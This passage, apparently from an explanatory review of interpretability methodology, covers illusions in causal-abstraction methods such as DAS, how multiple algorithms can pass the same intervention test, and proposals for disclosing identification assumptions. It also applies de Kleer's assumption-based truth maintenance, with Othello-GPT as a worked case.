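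The excess came largely from the training objective. DAS normally uses a loss that keeps falling as the effect grows. Just before the output, directions trained this way typically moved the answer 1.6 to 3 times as far as replacing the entire input did, depending on the model. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, the median error was 3%.

A larger effect is not, by itself, better evidence that a direction represents the concept. A defender of DAS could say that the learned direction has a larger effect than the whole activation because it isolates the concept from a second feature that pulls the output back. But for subject–verb agreement, the difference in effect was about the same size when the sentence pairs differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural.

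### Joining two unrelated directions

The original illusion involves a direction that is inactive on ordinary inputs. *Parasite Features* shows that a mapping can produce a similar effect from two normally active directions if one separates the inputs and the other steers the output.

Suppose x is −1 for masculine subjects and 1 for feminine ones, and the model writes a plural verb if y is above 0. All the subjects are singular, so y is always −1. If the mapping must be a rotation, swapping the value along one direction between a masculine and a feminine subject can raise y by at most 1, which isn't enough for a plural verb. But with a general linear mapping, the same kind of swap can raise x by 2 and y by 3, which makes the verb plural. Gender then appears to control whether the verb is plural, although English has no such rule and the model doesn't follow one.

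Sutter, Yao and colleagues found this in Pythia 1B, using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also proved that it can happen with rotations alone, under stricter conditions.

Their other example is one that researchers could easily mistake for a real finding. A plausible algorithm for two-digit addition has a variable for whether to carry a one. For 27 + 64, swapping in "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the more flexible mapping succeeded. Three further results count against the discovery:

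- Deleting the two dimensions that the mapping used barely affected the model's accuracy at addition (98.8% instead of 99.1%).
- The direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. For genuine subject–verb agreement, the two could line up.
- The same method could link the carry to changes in the answer other than 10.

The first result isn't conclusive on its own, because other parts of a model can compensate for a deletion. Together, the results make it unlikely that the model adds numbers using the variable that the mapping found. The model could still represent the carry nonlinearly.

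### Many explanations that pass

Even a linear mapping may not single out one algorithm. The network that adds a, b and c also passes the test for a + (b + c). With the same base and source as before, the source's value of b + c is 6, so the algorithm outputs 1 + 6 = 7. Patching along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives (1, 2.5, 3.5), which the network adds up to 7. The test for (a + c) + b works the same way. All three algorithms pass perfectly, although the network adds the numbers in one step and computes none of the intermediate sums separately.

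The location of a variable can be just as uncertain. Copying the first two neurons together also gives 6 + 1 + 3 = 10, so a + b can be mapped to either a plane or a single direction. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that agreement under interventions doesn't show where the network represents each variable. To show that, a researcher also has to match each variable to its own part of the network.

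Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem in networks small enough to search systematically. They trained networks with two hidden layers to compute logic gates, such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They first counted the circuits, or subsets of the network, that reproduced the gate perfectly, and the interpretations that fit each circuit. They also counted the algorithms that aligned perfectly with the network and the places where each could align. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network and that one algorithm could fit several subspaces. Their circuit counts are lower bounds because they considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network.

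Many algorithms can compute even a function as simple as XOR. Suppose an algorithm applies two gates to the inputs and a third gate to the results. There are 16 possible gates on two inputs, which gives 16³ = 4,096 such algorithms, and 168 of them compute XOR. Most of these already compute XOR or its opposite in the first step, but 40 don't. One of the 40 computes "a or b, but not both", and another computes "a without b, or b without a". Some of the 40 differ only in the order or sign of their intermediate results. Interventions can rule out some candidates, but a researcher who tests only one and finds that it passes doesn't know how many others would also pass.

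This also applies to the circuit for indirect object identification, for which the best-supported wording is "a circuit" rather than "the circuit".

### Matching the wording to the evidence

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims using Judea Pearl's three levels of causal questions. Association concerns what goes together, intervention concerns what happens on average when we change something, and a counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case. The paper uses refusal to illustrate that evidence at one level doesn't establish a claim at the next.

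| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Activations predict whether the model refuses | "Refusal can be decoded from this layer" | "This layer computes refusal" |
| Changing the activation changes how often the model refuses | "Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions" | "This is the refusal mechanism", or "it will work on new jailbreaks" |
| For one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have caused refusal | "This change would have caused refusal in this run" | "It would do so for other prompts" |

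Averages can hide differences between cases. If an intervention raises the refusal rate from 30% to 50%, it may have turned 20% of all responses into refusals, or turned 40% into refusals and another 20% from refusals into answers.

Counterfactuals, the third level, are easier to test in a network than in medicine because a researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. A counterfactual about a concept, such as "the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful", is harder to test. The researcher has to know which change to the activation alters this recognition and nothing else, and that depends on the mapping between activations and concepts.

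In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half used wording that could imply more than the method had shown. Typical examples were "encodes" for a probe result and "the circuit" for a patching result. Language models did most of the classification, and their classifications agreed only moderately. Treating some common phrases more leniently lowered the share from 53.5% to 47%. The study measured wording, and Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

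Causal findings best survive a change in assumptions about representation when they describe the intervention and its effect. "Replacing this head's output changed the answer on these prompts" needs no revision if features turn out to be curved or nonlinear. "The model stores S along this direction" must be narrowed to "swapping this direction had the effect that S would have, on inputs the mapping was not fitted to". The narrower claim also requires a comparison with the effect of swapping the whole activation. Engels and colleagues made that comparison in their weekday experiments and found that the partial swap had no larger effect.

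The claim "the network implements this algorithm" should be narrowed to "this algorithm predicts the network's outputs under these swaps, with mappings of this kind". The original claim is unsupported if it was meant to rule out other algorithms that the researcher never tested.

Some causal tests avoid the mapping by changing the input, as Wang and colleagues did when they repeated the correct name. Their result doesn't depend on whether the model's internal units are heads, neurons or directions, but it can't show which units cause the behavior.

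## How to record what a finding depends on

To tell whether a finding survives a change in an assumption, readers need to know whether the finding relied on it. Interpretability papers rarely list their assumptions in one place, so readers usually have to work them out from the methods. In 2026 several groups of researchers proposed that authors write their assumptions down. Other researchers might then be able to use a technique from the 1980s to trace the consequences when an assumption fails.

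### An audit of disclosure

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, May 2026) audited ten interpretability papers, including Wang and colleagues' on indirect object identification and Bricken and colleagues' on sparse autoencoders. None of the ten had a section on its identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for the evidence to single out one explanation. Six discussed some of these conditions in other sections, and four stated none.

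The idea of identification comes from fields such as economics. Suppose people who took a training course earn $2,000 a year more than people who didn't. That gap equals the effect of the course only if the two groups would otherwise have earned the same. If the people who signed up were more ambitious, the assumption fails, however precisely economists measured the gap. Economists expect a paper to state such assumptions early, and Lin and Liu want the same from interpretability papers that make causal claims.

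Lin and Liu argue that researchers often offer validation in place of identification. A validation metric, such as a circuit's faithfulness score, describes what happened when researchers intervened, but it doesn't explain why that result points to one mechanism rather than another. For activation patching, they give the size of the patch's effect as the usual metric. Measuring the effect can't test the assumptions that the patched parts account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant one, because a dormant or parallel pathway could have produced the effect, as in the patching illusion.

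Lin and Liu counted five of the ten papers as using a validation metric to support a causal claim without separately stating what that claim required. Only two clearly separated validation from identification, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

A second audit of 30 papers also found no section on identification assumptions. But the two coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, research area, venue and year. They couldn't have seen such a section in the main text, so this result adds very little to the first audit. Lin and Liu also don't say whether the 30 papers include the first ten.

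The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper had at least partly disclosed its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of papers, and these figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 42% agreement. Cohen's kappa was 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Lin and Liu explain that the coders differed over whether informal remarks about limitations counted. They reasonably argue that this disagreement strengthens the case for stating assumptions clearly, but it also makes the detailed counts unreliable. They counted either 19 or 26 of the 30 papers as substituting validation for identification, depending on how they resolved disagreements.

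The first audit also has limits. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, had a single coder assess them, and warn against treating the results as an estimate for the whole field. Some of the coding also seems harsh. They recorded no test of assumptions in the paper by Wang and colleagues, even though that paper tested whether its circuit was complete and reported sets of heads for which it wasn't. The audit is decent evidence that authors don't gather their assumptions in one place, but weaker evidence that they ignore them.

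### Five requirements

Lin and Liu would ask authors to do five things:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the cause.
3. Include a numbered section of identification assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions change if it is violated, or a statement of what finding would count against it.
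5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the main assumptions fail.

For the indirect object identification circuit, the numbered section would list three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway that does the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behavior of interest. Lin and Liu want conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML to add the requirements to their submission checklists.

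The fifth requirement is the most useful for deciding which part of a finding survives, because an author who writes "if patching activates a parallel circuit, we have shown only that these heads can change the answer" has already worked out the narrower claim.

### What other researchers would record

Yao and colleagues' exact test involves an object, a procedure and a property. They want authors to name all three, along with the reading point, which is the place in the network where the authors recorded the activations. Authors don't need to use the language of group theory, but readers should be able to identify these choices from the claim without studying the code.

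If a record of a steering experiment gives only the strength, readers can't tell how large a vector the researcher added. Yao and colleagues compare one method that rescales its steering vectors to a common length across behaviors with another that leaves them unscaled. If a vector has length 8 and the common length is 2, steering at strength 3 adds a vector of length 6 under the first method and 24 under the second. The reading point also matters because researchers often reuse a direction from one layer at another. The vectors at both layers have the same number of entries, but the same direction may not have the same meaning in both.

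Lee and colleagues would record the model, the location, the definition of the feature and the dataset. The definition is needed because the same name can refer to different features. One paper studied gender through word pairs such as "king" and "queen", while another studied gender bias in sentences about nurses. Evidence for a gender direction in one case therefore doesn't support the same claim in the other.

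Their definition of a feature also includes a measure of error and a tolerance. If probes may misclassify up to 5% of squares, Othello-GPT represents "mine", "yours" and "empty" linearly, because the best linear probes for them misclassify only 0.4%. It doesn't represent "black", "white" and "empty" linearly, because the best linear probes for those misclassify 25%. With a tolerance of 30%, both sets would count as linearly represented.

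Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. Authors who use it state what they measured, whether their method gives associational, interventional or counterfactual evidence, and which of these their claim needs. If the evidence falls short, they strengthen the method or weaken the claim. They also list the alternatives they haven't ruled out, the conditions they varied, and the setting the result applies to, such as English subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

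*Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes a similar idea for work that uses language models to make scientific discoveries. Its "mechanism cards" are short appendices that separate assumptions about the mechanism from assumptions about how the measurements relate to it. That distinction would suit interpretability, where "the model adds these two features together" is an assumption about the mechanism and "this probe measures the first feature" is an assumption about measurement.

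All of these researchers want claims to be clear enough that readers don't have to guess what "represents" or "the circuit" means. Lin and Liu, Lee and colleagues, and Joshi and colleagues also want authors to distinguish information that a probe can read from information that the model uses. Yao and colleagues, like Lee and colleagues, specify the claim precisely but don't ask what remains of it if an assumption fails. Lin and Liu ask that question but don't explicitly require the layer or the dataset. A useful record would specify the claim precisely, including the layer and dataset, and state what remains if an assumption fails.

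None of these papers reports that a conference, journal or laboratory has adopted its scheme. In June 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field still had no widely accepted and consistently enforced way to audit its experiments. They describe two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same network behavior. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared directly because their methods differed.

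### Tracing the consequences of a failed assumption

Lan and colleagues also propose software that links each claim to the evidence, assumptions and other claims it depends on. If an assumption turned out to be false, the software would mark the claim as very dubious and alert people who follow it. That label would be too drastic for a claim that also had other support.

*An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986) describes a way to handle such cases. A truth maintenance system (TMS) records the reasoning behind a program's conclusions. Earlier systems marked each statement as believed or not believed, and had to keep all the believed statements consistent. De Kleer's system instead labels each statement with the sets of assumptions that would support it. One application was finding faults in electronic circuits, where the program predicts voltages by assuming that each component works. If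 a prediction conflicts with a measurement, at least one of the assumptions behind it is wrong.

Each set of assumptions in a statement's label is enough by itself to support the statement. When a conclusion follows from two statements, the system pairs each set in one statement's label with each set in the other's and merges each pair. It then deletes any merged set that contains a known contradiction or a smaller sufficient set. A conclusion currently has support if researchers still accept every assumption in at least one set in its label.

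For example, suppose researchers study how a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They make four assumptions:

- D: the entries of a learned dictionary are the units the model computes with.
- N: the model's neurons are the units it computes with.
- P: the interventions act through pathways that the model normally uses.
- T: the texts used to label the dictionary entries are typical of what the model reads.

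The first finding, that the model has a unit for Texas, is based on the label of a dictionary entry and depends on D and T. The second is that the model works out the state before the capital. One experiment supporting it changes dictionary entries and depends on D and P. Another changes neurons and depends on N and P. The third finding, that the model uses its Texas unit to answer, follows from the first two. Combining their sets of assumptions gives {D, P, T} and {D, N, P, T}. The system deletes the second set because it contains the first.

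| Finding | Sufficient sets of assumptions | After withdrawing D |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a unit for Texas | {D, T} | No support |
| The model works out the state before the capital | {D, P} or {N, P} | {N, P} |
| The model uses its Texas unit to answer | {D, P, T} | No support |

If researchers stop believing D, the first and third findings lose all their support, but the second still has the experiment on neurons. If they stop believing P instead, the second finding loses the evidence from both its experiments, because both assumed P. The labels therefore show where experiments that seem independent share an assumption.

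D and N also contradict each other if the model can compute with only one set of units. An older truth maintenance system would have had to drop one, but de Kleer's can keep both as long as no conclusion depends on both at once. The second finding holds under either assumption, so researchers can accept it before settling the dispute about units.

A finding can lose its support and still be true. The model may have a Texas unit even if the dictionary no longer gives a reason to think so. The system marks a finding as either supported or unsupported, with nothing in between, and it can't narrow a claim by itself. The narrower claim "Changing this dictionary entry changed the answer on these prompts" would need its own record, which would stay in place when D fails. These limits are a good reason to record a finding's observation, object and claim separately.

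Evidence in interpretability usually comes in degrees, so Lan and colleagues suggest using probabilistic logic to weight claims. The weights could seem more precise than the evidence allows. It is harder to choose a number for "this intervention uses a normal pathway" than to say that a claim depends on it.

Someone also has to enter the dependencies. Lan and colleagues propose using AI agents to trace long chains of claims, with people checking the results. A first pass may not cost much. Joshi and colleagues estimate that using language models to classify claims 1,468 times cost about $139, or roughly 9 cents each. But those models only had to choose among three levels of evidence, which is easier than finding the assumptions behind a claim, and they agreed only moderately about the level each claim implied.

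### A record for the Othello board

The Othello finding is a good test case because researchers have already revised it once. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) adds evidence about what the probes detect. It compares their accuracy with a floor, the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple summary of the input. For Othello, the summary showed which player had placed each disc but ignored every later flip.

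With the labels "black", "white" and "empty", the floor was 80% and the linear probe reached only 74%. Garg measures the share of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy that a probe recovers, which here is

(0.74 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The negative score means that the probe did worse than a classifier that did not account for flips. With the labels "mine", "yours" and "empty", the floor was 81%, and the linear probe reached 99%, recovering 92% of the gap. This is strong evidence that the second probe detects the effects of flips and not just who placed each disc.

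The record below is an original illustration compiled from published results. None of the researchers published it in this form.

- Observation: on games of random legal moves, linear probes classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" with up to 99.6% accuracy. When researchers add probe vectors to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves have 0.10 errors per position, judged against the altered board. Without an edit, they have 2.68.
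- Object: directions in the residual stream for the three possible states of each square.
- Claim: Othello-GPT stores the state of each square along these directions and uses it to predict legal moves.

| Assumption | Evidence for it | What would count against it | Weaker claim to fall back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model works out the board, and the probe only reads it | The probe is linear and far exceeds the floor | Equal accuracy on an untrained network or from a simple summary of the moves | A linear function can predict the board from the activations |
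| "Mine", "yours" and "empty" are the model's own categories | Linear probes are much less accurate with "black" and "white" | Other labels that are as easy to read and give better control over the moves | These labels are one way to read the board linearly |
| Each square has its own directions | Separate probes work for each square, and researchers can flip one disc | A description with parts shared between squares that predicts the effects of edits better | The board lies in a subspace that separate probes can read |
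| Edits act through the model's normal pathways | The predicted moves change as the rules of Othello require | Edits with a larger effect than copying the whole activation from a game with the altered board | Adding these vectors changes the moves as if a disc had flipped |

The third assumption may already need revising. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colors are distinct concepts, a structure that a collection of separate probes doesn't capture. If a description with shared parts turns out to be better, the object in the record will change, but the probes' accuracy and the effects of the edits won't.

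The claim covers only one model, so it doesn't need an assumption about others. A claim about more models would need its own evidence, and some exists. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work that found linear board representations even in transformers with one layer and one attention head. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) trained larger models, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral, on Othello and also concluded that they learn the board.

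### Objections to disclosure

Authors could fill these records with boilerplate. Lin and Liu acknowledge this risk and would ask reviewers to distinguish substantive statements from perfunctory ones. Reviewers could check whether a sentence would fit equally well in another paper. "Our probe may detect a correlated feature" fits almost any probing study, whereas "A classifier given who placed each disc, but not which discs flipped, might do as well" fits only a study of Othello and describes an experiment that someone can run. Requiring authors to say what would count against each assumption should therefore help, although they could still choose an easy test. Lan and colleagues also warn that a completed checklist can give a false sense of rigor, and would treat it as only one part of a study's evaluation.

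Others think it is too early for standards, because researchers still disagree about basic terms such as "feature". Lin and Liu reply that they don't impose a particular theory of causation and ask only for assumptions the methods already need. Lan and colleagues point to biology, where researchers agreed in 2001 on the minimum information to report about microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once. They would let the community revise interpretability guidelines as the field changes.

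These replies support a short record better than a long one. The coders' low agreement in the larger audit suggests that researchers don't yet agree on what counts as disclosing an assumption. It should be easier to agree on whether a paper names its model, layer, labels and dataset. Conferences could start by requiring those details and keep the list of assumptions voluntary until reviewers have more experience with it.

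Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test is weak evidence of success at the real goal unless the test rules out explanations that would pass it and then fail in use. They cite probes built on sparse autoencoders that failed when the data changed. Their argument responds to a pragmatic approach, which Neel Nanda and others defended in 2025, that judges interpretability by success on well-chosen test tasks. It also applies to engineers who say they only need a tool that works.

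The engineers are partly right. If an engineer uses a probe to flag harmful requests to one fixed model, and tests it on realistic requests, it doesn't matter whether the model represents harmfulness as a direction. Lin and Liu would exempt such work as long as the write-up contains no causal language. But the engineer needs to record the model, the layer and the test data, because a change to the model, such as compression, can stop the probe from working.

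Authors can't list assumptions they haven't noticed, and this is the hardest objection to answer. De Kleer acknowledged that deciding which assumptions to create can be difficult. In 2022, Li and colleagues would probably not have listed "black and white are the right labels" as an assumption, although their conclusion that the board representation was essentially nonlinear depended on it.

Authors can still record their choices without knowing which ones matter. For example, the sentence "Linear probes for black, white and empty were wrong on 20.4% of squares" includes the labels, so a later reader can see that other labels could be tried. Lee and colleagues propose requiring a definition of the feature, which would have recorded this choice before anyone knew it was important.

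Researchers can also find some hidden assumptions by checking whether a result changes when they alter a network's weights without changing its outputs, as Karasan did. This check wouldn't have caught the problem with the Othello labels, because changing the labels doesn't change the network.

In cases like that, it helps to use one of de Kleer's devices, which attaches to an inference the extra assumption that the inference is sound, so that it is easy to withdraw. A record for the 2022 Othello paper could have included the assumption "poor linear probes for black and white show that the board representation is nonlinear", even if nobody knew how it might fail. When Nanda and colleagues found that linear probes could read "mine" and "yours", researchers could have withdrawn that one assumption. This would have removed the support for the conclusion about nonlinearity without affecting the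 evidence that the model used the board.
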